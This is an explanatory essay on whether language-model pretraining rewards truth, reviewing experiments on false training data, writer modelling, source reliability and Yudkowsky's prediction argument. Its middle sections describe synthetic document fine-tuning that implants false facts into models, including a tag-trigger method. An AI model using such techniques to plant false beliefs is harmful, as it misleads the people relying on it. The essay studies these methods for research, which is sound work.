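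When the errors in the training text are random, models give correct solutions more often than those solutions appear in the text, even when errors outnumber them. With one, two or four wrong solutions for every right one, a model that reproduced these frequencies would give the right one 50%, 33.3% and 20% of the time. The 86-million-parameter models gave it 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1% of the time. This advantage did not shrink as the proportion of errors rose, though some of its apparent growth disappears when the solutions have equal lengths.

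Krestnikov tried something similar with 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In the consistent version, he replaced each name with the same substitute throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". This example is slightly awkward for a test of truth, since "Paris is the capital of France" would become another true sentence. Models picked the original paragraph 46% to 49% of the time, so they showed no preference for it. With random substitutes, they picked the original about 70% of the time, but this figure can't be interpreted because a model that only reproduced frequencies would pick the original nearly every time.

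Counting every possible error doesn't help with prose either. When Krestnikov restricted the test to paragraphs with a single name, each name had about 2,800 possible substitutes. Even the largest model trained on unaltered paragraphs gave the true name a share of only 5.6%. The exact baseline, the best feature of these experiments, is available only for text whose errors someone can list.

### False documents and pretrained models

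Krestnikov's models began with no knowledge, so his false rules competed only with the corresponding true rules. In a large pretrained model, a new falsehood also competes with everything the model has already learned. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Believe It or Not* using *synthetic document fine-tuning*. They had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that all assumed some false fact, then trained an existing model on them. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model with 70 billion parameters, and 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.

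The experiments used 24 false facts of varying plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, so the model had read nothing that contradicted them. Some were believable but false accounts of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others were technical claims that sound right until someone checks them, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. The least plausible, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

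After training, the models treated most of the falsehoods as true. They used them even in tasks that never mentioned them, such as writing software for an oven. They mostly repeated the false claims even when told that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. The same was true through four rounds of argument with another model that pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning didn't help much, as models switched between the false claim and the true one partway through in at most about 10% of cases. By contrast, models given the false fact only in a prompt often abandoned it when challenged.

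Most of the failures involved facts that contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. There were partial successes even in this group. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

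Consistency made a large difference here, as it did with Krestnikov's false rule. Slocum and colleagues made the model's beliefs much stronger by revising the documents so that they agreed with one background story and stated it clearly. It made almost no difference whether the documents attributed the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody. But the documents contained no rival account, so the experiment measures how easily a large body of one-sided text can overwrite what a model learned earlier, not which of two equally common accounts a model would prefer.

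### Conflict with wider knowledge

A defender of the compression argument would expect a model to accept a falsehood less readily the more it conflicts with the other text the model has to predict. Slocum and colleagues found some support for this. The probability the original model gave to a false answer predicted how well the model later accepted the falsehood, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most of their tests. Falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge also required more documents, and more varied ones. Acceptance of one such falsehood fell from 80% to 50% when the model was trained on 2,000 documents repeatedly instead of 40,000 once each.

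However, a model can assign a claim a low probability for two reasons. The claim may conflict with many other things the model has learned, as inverse cube gravity conflicts with the orbits of the planets. Or the training text may have stated the opposite very often, as with 350°F in cake recipes, from which little else follows. Only the first reason would support the compression argument, and the study doesn't separate the two. The background stories also made conflict less likely to matter, because they explained away some of the contradictions that a falsehood would cause.

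Resistance to a new claim is also different from a preference for truth. If a model had learned a well-connected falsehood during pretraining, it would presumably show the same resistance to documents stating the truth.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a smaller study of models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, suggests the opposite. It estimated beliefs from the models' internal activations and found that, among statements related to the implanted falsehood, belief rose most in those the model had rated least likely. Strong prior beliefs therefore seemed to offer no protection. I would not put much weight on this, because a statement rated near zero has far more room to rise than to fall. The measure is also doubtful, because even before any training on false facts, it gave the 8-billion-parameter model a 40% belief that the results of mathematical expressions depend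 on where you are.

The closest thing to a direct test is a side experiment by Krestnikov. He added steps to the false-rule problems that checked the results against other kinds of mathematics, so the false rule was no longer isolated. Pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest model and from 51.4% to 60.5% in the largest. The compression argument predicts such a rise, but Krestnikov did not measure the share in this experiment, so some or all of the rise could again come from splitting.

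### Falsehoods tied to a context

A model can also learn a falsehood without applying it everywhere. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the least plausible false claims but had little or no effect on the others, even though the model could recognize the documents as false when asked about them. In another version, they trained the model on conversations in which its instructions labelled the claims as false and told it to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer asserted the claims. They attribute this to the training changing how the model played a role but not its ordinary answers, though they did not test this directly.

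Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used context in the opposite way, to make a model believe whatever it was told. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a tag stating the fact. They then put new false facts in the tag. After training on 10,000 facts, the model treated the new ones as its own knowledge on simple questions 86% of the time, up from 9% before training. The most blatant falsehoods remained hard to implant, and the model abandoned false facts more readily when challenged than models trained on documents about a single fact.

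Without the tag, the model was no more likely than before to treat the false facts as true, provided that the training changed it slowly enough. It also remained fairly good at distinguishing real things from invented ones, while models trained on one falsehood without a tag got worse at this. So when the text indicates which falsehood is coming, a model can learn to predict it and keep most of its other knowledge. Ordinary text contains many such signs, and the writer's identity is often the most useful.

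## The reply that a predictor need only model the writers

A sceptic can further argue that knowing the facts would not improve the predictions of a language model that had a perfect *writer model*, an internal representation of what a writer believes, wants and tends to get wrong. Such a language model would already predict the writer's mistakes as well as everything else the writer wrote.

### The independence argument

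Let *W* stand for the facts, *B* for the writers' beliefs (and anything else in their heads that affects what they write) and *T* for the text. If facts affect text only through beliefs, then the text is independent of the facts once the beliefs are fixed:

*P*(*T* | *B*, *W*) = *P*(*T* | *B*)

Someone who firmly believes that Sydney is Australia's capital will write "Sydney" just as often whichever city is really the capital. The lowest average loss that a predictor can reach if it knows *B* is the entropy *H*(*T* | *B*). Because *T* is independent of *W* given *B*, this equals *H*(*T* | *B*, *W*), so knowing the truth as well would not lower that minimum.

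Facts are also no better a guide to text than beliefs are. The mutual information *I*(*W*; *T*) is the average number of bits by which knowing *W* lowers the loss on *T*. A predictor that learns both *W* and *B* gains the same total whichever it learns first, so

*I*(*B*; *T*) + *I*(*W*; *T* | *B*) = *I*(*W*; *T*) + *I*(*B*; *T* | *W*)

Independence makes *I*(*W*; *T* | *B*) zero, and *I*(*B*; *T* | *W*) can't be negative. It follows that *I*(*W*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*B*; *T*).

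Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves a related result about the representations inside a language model. If a summary of the earlier text determines the probabilities of the next token, no richer representation can lower the loss. But the loss is higher than necessary if the summary treats contexts with different next-token probabilities as the same. So a sceptic has to show that working out the truth never changes the best prediction a model can make from text alone.

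More general theory doesn't settle this. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) shows that next-token prediction can lead a model to approximately represent the probabilities of the hidden concepts that generated its text. These concepts can be anything that generates text, and a sceptic will say that they are the writers' beliefs. The result also requires the text to leave little doubt about the concepts, and text full of misconceptions may not meet that requirement when the concepts are facts.

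### A misconception that 80% of writers hold

Suppose a question has two possible answers and 80% of writers give the false one. A model that has learned this frequency has an average loss of

0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits

If the model also learns which answer is true, its best prediction and its loss do not change, because the same 80% of writers still give the false one.

More information about the writers would improve a model's predictions. Suppose half the statements come from a forum where 95% of people hold the misconception, and half from a magazine where 65% do. A model that distinguishes the forum from the magazine can reduce its loss to 0.61 bits. With information about each writer's belief, it could reduce its loss to zero, if people write what they believe.

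| What the model knows | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| Only that there are two answers | 1.00 |
| That 80% of writers hold the misconception | 0.72 |
| The 80% figure and the true answer | 0.72 |
| The 80% figure and where each statement appeared | 0.61 |
| Each writer's belief | 0.00 |

For a misconception like this one, the sceptic is simply right.

### When the model has to infer the beliefs

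But the independence argument is about a predictor that knows *B*, and no language model does. It has only other text, *C*, from which it must infer what a writer believes. The truth then lowers the loss by

*I*(*W*; *T* | *C*) = *H*(*T* | *C*) − *H*(*T* | *C*, *W*)

This is zero if *C* already shows what people will say. Otherwise, knowing the truth will usually help predict what they say, because what people believe depends partly on the facts.

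Suppose people answer questions like "Is 17 × 43 larger than 19 × 39?" correctly 80% of the time. If the question is new, a model that knows this rate but hasn't worked out the answer can only give "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of 1 bit. If it works out that the answer is no (731 against 741), it can give "no" a probability of 0.8, and its average loss falls to 0.72 bits.

The gain practically disappears if the model can read many other people's answers to the same question. If people answer independently of each other once the truth is fixed, a single earlier answer lowers the loss to 0.90 bits without the model doing any arithmetic, three lower it to 0.82, and ten to 0.74. With a thousand earlier answers, working out the truth lowers the loss by practically nothing more.

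However many people answer a two-answer question, knowing the truth can save at most 1 bit over all their answers combined, because one bit is enough to state which answer is true. In this example, it saves 0.28 bits on the first answer and 0.93 over the first ten. The total is smaller when people share errors. If people are right 80% of the time because everyone is right about four questions in five and wrong about the fifth, the first answer to a question shows what everyone else will say. Knowing the truth then saves 0.28 bits on that answer and nothing on later ones.

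A model therefore gains much from working out truths only if its training text contains a great many different questions, most of which are answered no more than a few times. This is probably true of homework forums and bug reports, but people answer the same few questions about knuckle-cracking many times.

The saving also depends on how accurate the writers are. If they are right 60% of the time, access to the truth saves only 0.03 bits on a new question, while at 99% it saves 0.92. Writers who are right only 20% of the time give the same saving as those who are right 80% of the time, because with two possible answers a model with access to the truth can predict the other one. Strictly, then, the saving requires only that the writers' answers depend on the facts in some regular way.

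A half-learned skill lowers a model's loss only a little. If the model's own working is right 70% of the time and its predictions allow for the errors, its loss falls only to 0.96 bits. Training may therefore push the model only weakly towards the skill until it is already fairly good at it.

All this assumes that the model can work out the truth. The answer to the multiplication question follows from the question itself, so the model needs more computation but no more information. But to tell which of two villages gets more rain, the model would need evidence from other text, such as local weather reports.

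So both sides are right about different text. Working out the truth helps a model predict what competent writers say about new questions when little other text directly shows what they think. It doesn't help the model predict misconceptions that people often repeat.

### What predicting a mistake requires

A writer model has to represent mistakes somehow, and some ways of doing this involve the right answer while others don't.

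A model can predict when people will repeat a common myth, such as that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, by memorizing that people say it and roughly which people do, without using any information about the state of anyone's joints.

A model needs more to predict errors that come from a faulty method. For 47 × 6, a pupil who never carries works out that 6 × 7 is 42, writes the 2, forgets the 4, works out that 6 × 4 is 24, and gets 242. A model can predict 242 by running the same faulty procedure without computing 282, but it still needs most of the steps of multiplication. Krestnikov's false rules were errors of this kind, and his models learned them as easily as the correct ones.

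A pupil who multiplies properly but sometimes slips, however, might write 272, 281 or 292 instead of 282. These numbers have little in common except that they are close to 282, so a model has to compute 282 to predict them well. Suppose the pupil is right 80% of the time and otherwise writes one of ten nearby numbers with equal probability. A model that has computed 282 has a loss of about 1.4 bits, while one that knows only that the answer has three digits has a loss of about 9.8. Slips outside arithmetic can work in the same way. A writer who misremembers the year of a treaty is probably off by only a few years, so knowing the true year helps a model predict the year they write.

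A model often can't tell what sort of writer it is predicting. If it doesn't know whether a pupil carries, it has to give some probability to 282, the right answer, and some to 242, the answer without carrying, so it needs both calculations. Once it has seen enough of the pupil's work to be sure that the pupil doesn't carry, the right answer no longer helps it predict what that pupil will write.

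In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues looked for signs of this double calculation. They trained a small transformer on equations by simulated writers. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction, and each writer tended to use one or the other. The researchers then trained *linear probes* on the model's internal activations just before it gave an answer. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a given piece of information in those activations.

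A probe could read off the true answer 93% of the time when the writer usually used the false meanings, and the false answer 79% of the time when the writer usually used the true ones. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation, which the model did not need to compute, were right between 24% and 48% of the time. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes both answers and then picks the one that fits the writer.

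This fits the case of the unknown pupil fairly well. It doesn't show that the model derived the false answer from the true one, because the two came from separate, equally hard operations. The control probes also did well enough to suggest that a probe can detect, or partly compute, information the model isn't using.

### Grouping writers by reliability

The model in that experiment needed a way to tell which answer a writer would give. In real text no writer is right about everything, and knowing how accurate a doctor is about measles barely helps predict how accurate a historian is about the Thirty Years' War. Joshi and colleagues propose that models handle this by grouping writers. According to their *persona hypothesis*, truthful writers share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can learn to recognize this group, or *persona*, from the context and apply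 what it has learned about some members to the others.

If the hypothesis is right, facts are still useful to a model that predicts text by modelling the writers. Once the model has identified a reliable writer, it still has to predict what that writer will say about something new, and the best prediction is usually the truth.

Joshi and colleagues used the equations to test whether the grouping matters. In one version of the training text, some writers used the true meaning of every operator 80% to 100% of the time, and others did so less than 20% of the time. In another, each writer was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group. The researchers then trained the model on new writers' equations for three operators and tested its predictions for the fourth. When the text included a truthful group, the model predicted that a new writer who was truthful about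 three operators would be truthful about the fourth. Without a truthful group, its predictions showed no clear pattern, and it predicted that the most truthful of the new writers would get the fourth operator wrong.

However, Joshi and colleagues randomly chose which meaning of each operator to call true. The model had learned only that some writers agree with each other across operators, so swapping the labels would have changed nothing, as with the two equally short theories in the compression example.

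In another test, a probe predicted whether Alpaca, a language model with further training on instructions, would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully, using only the model's activations on the question. Its accuracy was about 70% at best. The wording of a question may therefore indicate what kind of writer is likely to answer it.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. Human judges rated 58% of its answers truthful, up from 32% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on false answers instead lowered the share to 7%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not raise truthfulness. The training questions didn't contain the facts needed for the test questions, so the model must have learned something more general, and a switch to a truthful persona would explain it.

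But the model could also have learned to contradict the question, which often works on TruthfulQA. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although false answers lowered it to 31%. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features define the persona and that those features may be superficial.

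### Learning which text to believe

Modelling a writer's reliability can also affect what a model learns. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning a model with 2.8 billion parameters on facts about 4,000 famous people, with their names replaced by random strings. Separate documents defined the strings, in effect stating that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Questions and answers elsewhere in the training text agreed with the definitions that had the reliable tag, for example by treating "xyz" as a queen, but not with those that had the unreliable tag.

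The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, with no questions or answers to show which were correct. When later asked questions, the model was more likely to answer as if a definition were true if it had the reliable tag. The effect was small, but it held up across 20 repetitions and grew with model size. The model had learned to predict both sets of definitions about equally well, so the effect arose because it had become more inclined to use statements that looked reliable, not just because it remembered them better.

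The model seems to have followed the tag as much as the source's record. When the tag gave no information about reliability, the model relied on whether a definition agreed with the other text. When the tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied on it even where it was wrong. It absorbed definitions with the reliable tag that the other text contradicted more than well-supported definitions with the unreliable tag. On one test, definitions with a completely new tag did better than those with the reliable tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain why.

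Ordinary text has no such tags, but it varies in style and spelling. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each in two styles. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on both versions and checked which version's facts the model then assigned a higher probability. Facts from a newspaper version received a higher probability than those from a novel 63.9% of the time, and than those from a social media post 60.7% of the time. Facts from correctly spelled text received a higher probability than those from misspelled text 59.5% of the time. Newspapers and scientific reports were about equal. The advantage of newspapers over novels held even when the test sentences were in the style of a novel. In another family of models, the advantage of newspapers over social media increased with model size.

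These preferences are sensible, since newspapers are presumably right more often than novels about where people were born. To find out what caused the preferences, Li and colleagues invented two groups of newspapers and made one group agree more often with the rest of the training text. When the groups conflicted about a person whom no other text described, the model came to prefer the group that had agreed more often elsewhere. This happened even when the only way to tell the groups apart was whether a newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000. The preference for newspaper style disappeared when the researchers made novels and newspapers agree equally often with the other text, and it reversed when nine in ten supporting texts agreed with the novels.

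In both studies, "reliable" means agreeing with the rest of the training text. Agreement is a good guide to truth when most text on a subject is right, but it makes a careful writer who corrects a popular myth look unreliable. But the models also applied what they had learned about a source to claims that no other text confirmed or denied. A source that agreed with other text on subjects where most people are right could therefore have some influence on the model on a subject where most people are wrong. Neither study tested that case, and both fine-tuned models on artificial text, so it is uncertain how much of this happens in pretraining.

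### Sources named in a prompt

Most studies from 2025 and 2026 have looked at claims in a prompt, and nearly all of them used models trained beyond next-token prediction. These studies show what finished models do with information about sources, which is only indirect evidence about how the models learned.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of conflicting statements about invented people and things, with each statement attributed to an invented source. Eleven of the models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All 13 tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

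But repetition could overturn these preferences. When the same social media user's claim appeared twice, the probability that the models favored it over a government agency's claim rose by about 30 percentage points on average, although the second copy added no evidence. When the prompt gave the claim once and named two users who supported it, the probability rose by only about 6 points. The models responded mainly to how often the claim appeared, whereas anyone judging reliability would consider how many people supported it. This is the behavior one would expect from a system trained on text in which common claims are the most likely to appear again.

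In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, each time telling the model that one of 132 real news sites gave a different figure and then asking again. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the size of the change in the model's answer had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity.

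The models could rate the reliability of the sites fairly well, but this had little effect on their answers unless someone asked for the ratings first. When the researchers asked them to rate a site's reliability before answering again, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with those of professional raters. The changes in their answers then followed their own ratings much more closely, with a correlation of 0.46.

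Telling a model how reliable a source is has mixed effects. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that Gemma followed wrong hints 1.3% of the time when the prompt described their source as 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time when the prompt described it as 90% reliable. GPT-5.4 changed very little. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a hint even when the prompt put its source's accuracy at 25%, which is no better than guessing on those questions, or at 0%, which would make the hint wrong. Instructions to disregard a source don't fully work either. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model kept unreliable documents out of its summaries completely. These documents influenced between 57% and 87% of the summaries by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3, depending on the model and the sources.

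A source's track record may be more useful to a model than a label. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which models adjusted their trust in other models based on past exchanges.

One result from Ashkinaze and colleagues poses a difficulty for the view that a language model is mainly a model of writers. Larger and newer models were better at changing their answers more when the new figure was closer to the truth than their own, but they were no better at taking the source into account. Training after pretraining may explain some of this, though, and even the best model, GPT-5, had a correlation of only 0.22.

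## Whether predicting text is harder than writing it

The sceptic's argument can make a writer model sound modest, as if it were only a list of people's beliefs and usual mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks that a really good one would have to be smarter than the writers. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he asks whether the difficulty of predicting all the text on the internet stops at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it. He answers that it doesn't, because predicting what someone will write can take more ability than writing it. ("GPTs" here means language models such as GPT-4.)

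If Yudkowsky is right, pretraining rewards abilities that no writer has. That would refute the idea that a model trained on human text can't become more intelligent than people. But Sutskever's argument works only if the extra ability produces truths that the writers missed, and some of Yudkowsky's cases support that claim much more than others.

### Yudkowsky's cases

Yudkowsky supposes that somewhere on the internet there is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes, such as 8,633, 89, 97. Whoever made the list chose the primes and multiplied them. A model reads the product first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. With primes of 300 digits each, a model that could factor the products would save nearly a thousand bits per entry, but no known method could do so in a practical amount of time on today's computers. Predicting the list is harder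 than writing it simply because the product, which the writer worked out last, comes first in the text.

A *hash function* turns any text into a short scrambled string. Computing a hash is quick, but there is no practical way to recover an arbitrary text from its hash. Anyone can therefore write a realistic list of hashes, each followed by its original text, by choosing the texts first. Predicting the texts in a particular list from their hashes would require breaking the hash function. Yudkowsky uses this example to distinguish producing a typical example of something from predicting a specific one, and he notes that pretraining rewards the second. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Tom Shlomi argued that if a text listed the outputs of logic circuits before their inputs, a good enough predictor of it could solve a vast range of search problems that have no known fast solution. He added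 that real models fall short because of their training and design, not because of the loss.

The same distinction applies to nonsense. If someone asks you to make up some words, you might say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". This takes no skill, because whatever you say counts as something a person would say. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has read everything you ever posted online and, after hearing the first three words, gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Its loss on that word would be 2.3 bits, compared with about 20 bits for a predictor that assigned equal probability to a million nonsense words. Such a mind would clearly be much more intelligent than you, but everything it needed to know to predict "mongo" would be about you.

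Writers also have more time than models. People spend hours or days polishing some of the text on the internet, while a model predicts each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Yudkowsky's example is a rap battle that takes a person an hour to write but that a model has to predict on the fly. This requires speed more than knowledge, and it is easier than it sounds because the model can read all the polished text up to the current word.

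Yudkowsky's last kind of case is human error. People don't foresee their own errors, so an observer who could predict them would have to know things about those people that they don't. An actress playing one of these people would make the same errors on cue without being prone to them. This is a good answer to the claim that a model that repeats human errors must share them. But the actress could play someone who blames arthritis on knuckle-cracking without knowing whether knuckle-cracking causes arthritis.

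### Sources that are cheap to run and costly to predict

The general point can be made without primes or people. Suppose a program prints lines of 101 bits. The first 100 are random. The last is a check bit, the *exclusive or* (XOR) of ten of the others, which means that it is 1 if an odd number of those ten are 1, and 0 otherwise. The ten positions are secret but stay the same from line to line, and the program flips the check bit 10% of the time. A predictor that knows the positions can give the likelier value a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of

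0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

A predictor that hasn't found the positions can do no better than giving each value 0.5, so its loss is 1 bit.

Running the program takes almost no work, but finding the positions is hard. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten positions from 100. Identifying the right ten takes about 44 bits, and each line supplies up to 0.53, so roughly a hundred lines contain enough information. However, a guess with nine of the ten positions right predicts the check bit no better than a coin toss, so a predictor gets no sign that it is close. With three secret positions instead of ten, there would be only 161,700 possibilities, and a laptop could try them all. Going from three to ten adds seven trivial steps to the program but multiplies the number of possibilities by about 100 million.

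Computer scientists call this *learning parity with noise*, and they believe no fast algorithm solves it in general. *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (2024) states the usual conjecture that the time needed grows almost exponentially with the number of bits. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) describes a source that outputs random bits followed by several noisy check bits. It proves that learning to predict such sources nearly as well as possible takes at least as much time or data as learning parity with noise.

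Predicting the check bit becomes easy once a model has found the secret positions, whereas factoring stays hard on every new entry, even if the model has learned exactly how the writer made the list.

A source can also need less memory than its predictor, even if it has no secrets. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) studies sequences of 0s and 1s in which the probabilities for each symbol depend only on the symbol before it. Suppose each symbol repeats the previous one 55% of the time. An exact predictor has to remember the last symbol, which takes one bit.

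A generator can need less memory. After a 0, it tosses a coin with a 55% chance of giving 0. After a 1, it has an 18% chance of writing another 1 without a toss, and otherwise it tosses the same coin. This produces the right statistics, and the generator only has to store whether to toss the coin for the next symbol. It tosses the coin 91% of the time, so it needs only 0.44 bits of memory on average. Ruebeck and colleagues proved that no generator of these sequences needs less.

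They also found that the gap between predicting and generating is widest when the sequence is almost random. As the 55% falls towards 50%, the memory the generator needs shrinks towards zero, while the predictor still needs a full bit. But the predictor also gains least from its memory near 50%. Even at 55%, remembering the last symbol lowers its loss by only 0.007 bits per symbol.

### Objections to the comparison with people

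Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs are training on a task harder than being an actual human. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in a comment on the essay that next-token prediction doesn't stop at human level, but thought the comparison was wrong. Brains also predict their next sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. Kulveit mentioned a friend whose work on the discovery of the Higgs boson required a predictive model of what very complicated detectors would record. Perfect prediction of either text or sensory input would require understanding practically everything, so the difficulty of perfect prediction can't show which learner will end up smarter. That depends on how each is built, what resources it has and what data it has to predict.

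Kulveit also objected that you can infer little about what a system will achieve from its incentives. People have an incentive to predict winning lottery numbers, but they can't. He expected a system with limited resources to use them where they lower its loss most, which probably wouldn't include modelling one person's nonsense words. He thought that the simplest way to predict systematic errors would often be to run the faulty process that causes them, and that random errors would be as unpredictable as the lottery. He is right about the pupil who never carries, but random errors such as slips are easier to predict if you know the right answer, so they aren't as unpredictable as the lottery.

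Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave an example of how a task can demand more skill than a model learns from training on it. In his version of rock paper scissors, you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that trains on this game and wins a third of the time does no better than one that plays at random.

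Yudkowsky responded that he had meant only that being human is not enough to do GPT's task. Later reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* remained divided. One reviewer accused him of advertising a bold claim and defending a modest one, and another thought he had reached the right conclusion by invalid reasoning. A defender replied that the essay is about the direction in which training pushes a model that is already roughly as capable as a person, not about what a perfect score would require, and that in Yudkowsky's cases further improvement still lowers the loss. This is probably the best reading of the essay. Read this way, the essay shows that the training task doesn't make models stop at human level, but not how far any real model will get.

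Christiano also asked how a model does its best thinking. A model could predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning through the story step by step, and use the predicted conclusion. If the second method works better, some of the model's ability consists of reasoning steps copied from people. Christiano thought that a nearly perfect predictor would have little use for copied steps, but that AI would transform the world well before reaching that point. Copied reasoning can lead to conclusions that nobody has written down, but it can also carry over people's bad reasoning habits, so it gives less reason to expect true conclusions than a direct ability to work things out would.

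Scott Alexander compares next-token prediction with how the brain learns in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). According to predictive coding, a theory of how the brain learns, the brain constantly adjusts itself to reduce errors in predicting what it senses. Alexander suggests that children learn addition partly because only addition lets them predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But people doing sums don't feel that they are predicting anything, and they aren't thinking about reproduction, although evolution selected their brains for it. In the same way, next-token prediction can shape an AI without describing how it thinks.

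Alexander's comparison works well against the people he is answering, who dismiss AIs as mere next-token predictors, but it gives less support to the claim about truth. If people are predictors too, then learning by prediction is compatible with real understanding, but also with believing the myth about knuckles. People can also check their beliefs against the world. Someone who wrongly believes that a stove is cold can touch it, whereas a base model only gets more text about stoves.

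### People and models at the same task

Good evidence supports Yudkowsky's modest claim that being human isn't enough to do a language model's task well. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people guessed the next token in random passages of web text and saw the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, they averaged 29% accuracy, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

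Tokens are often fragments of words, which may have put people at a disadvantage. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, the gap shrank considerably, though they couldn't tell whether fragments were the reason. In a second test, people saw two candidate tokens and said how likely each was to be the real one. From these answers, the researchers estimated that people had a higher loss than even small versions of GPT-2. But they thought this was partly because people are bad at stating calibrated probabilities. Participants could also choose from only 11 values between 1% and 99%.

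People could nevertheless write much more coherent text than GPT-2. Writing requires one reasonable continuation, while prediction requires a probability for every plausible one, including details that don't affect whether the text makes sense. Because people were better at writing and the models were better at predicting, it is hard to put the two tasks on a single scale of difficulty. GPT-2 beat people at the training task but would have been a terrible source of medical advice, so beating people at that task implies little else about a model.

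Guessing games may understate how well people predict. After "I purchased a", few people will guess either "banana" or "cassowary", so a test with a limited number of participants can't show how much more likely people find "banana" than "cassowary". Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, give this limitation as one reason why language models' probabilities explain reading effort better than people's guesses do.

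Reading speed avoids the problem, because people read predictable words faster without having to guess anything. Early studies found that language models better at predicting text also matched human reading times better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reports that from around 2022, better predictors matched reading times less well, as newer models began to predict words better than human readers do. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) describes the same inverse relationship.

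Oh and Linzen attribute the difference to memory. Many readers don't know that the next word after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" is "Tupelo", but a large model probably does. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while developers trained models such as Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. Models also have nearly perfect access to earlier parts of a text, so they can predict the return of a word that last appeared thousands of words earlier. Larger models had a bigger advantage over readers on proper names. Much of the models' lead therefore seems to come from remembering what somebody wrote. This helps a model know more than the average writer, but it isn't evidence that the model has found truths that every writer missed.

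### The size of the incentive

Even if a model could work out facts that no writer knew, pretraining might reward it very little for doing so. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on such a fact, and knowing the fact lowers the loss on that token by one bit. The model's average loss would then fall by 0.0001 bits per token, which is too little to notice. By comparison, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J had a loss of roughly 3.6 bits per token when Shlegeris and colleagues tested it on text held out from its training, and a model about a fifth of its size had a loss roughly 0.5 bits higher.

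But pretraining uses a great deal of text. In ten trillion tokens, a billion would depend on such facts, so knowing them would save a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. By the reasoning behind the two-part code, a theory that produced the whole saving would be worth including if it were shorter than this. But if each of the billion tokens depended on a separate fact, storing each fact would take at least as many bits as it saved. Pretraining therefore provides a substantial incentive to learn a theory or skill that applies to many unknown facts, but practically none to learn isolated facts.

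Training also has to find the theory. In a batch of a million tokens, about 100 would depend on unknown facts, so knowing all those facts would reduce the total loss by about 100 bits out of about 3.6 million. A signal this weak could still add up over many batches if a half-right theory gave part of that reduction. In noisy parity a half-right theory gives none, so gradient descent would have almost no signal to follow. Most real subjects are presumably easier, since a rough understanding of disease, for example, helps predict some of what doctors write.

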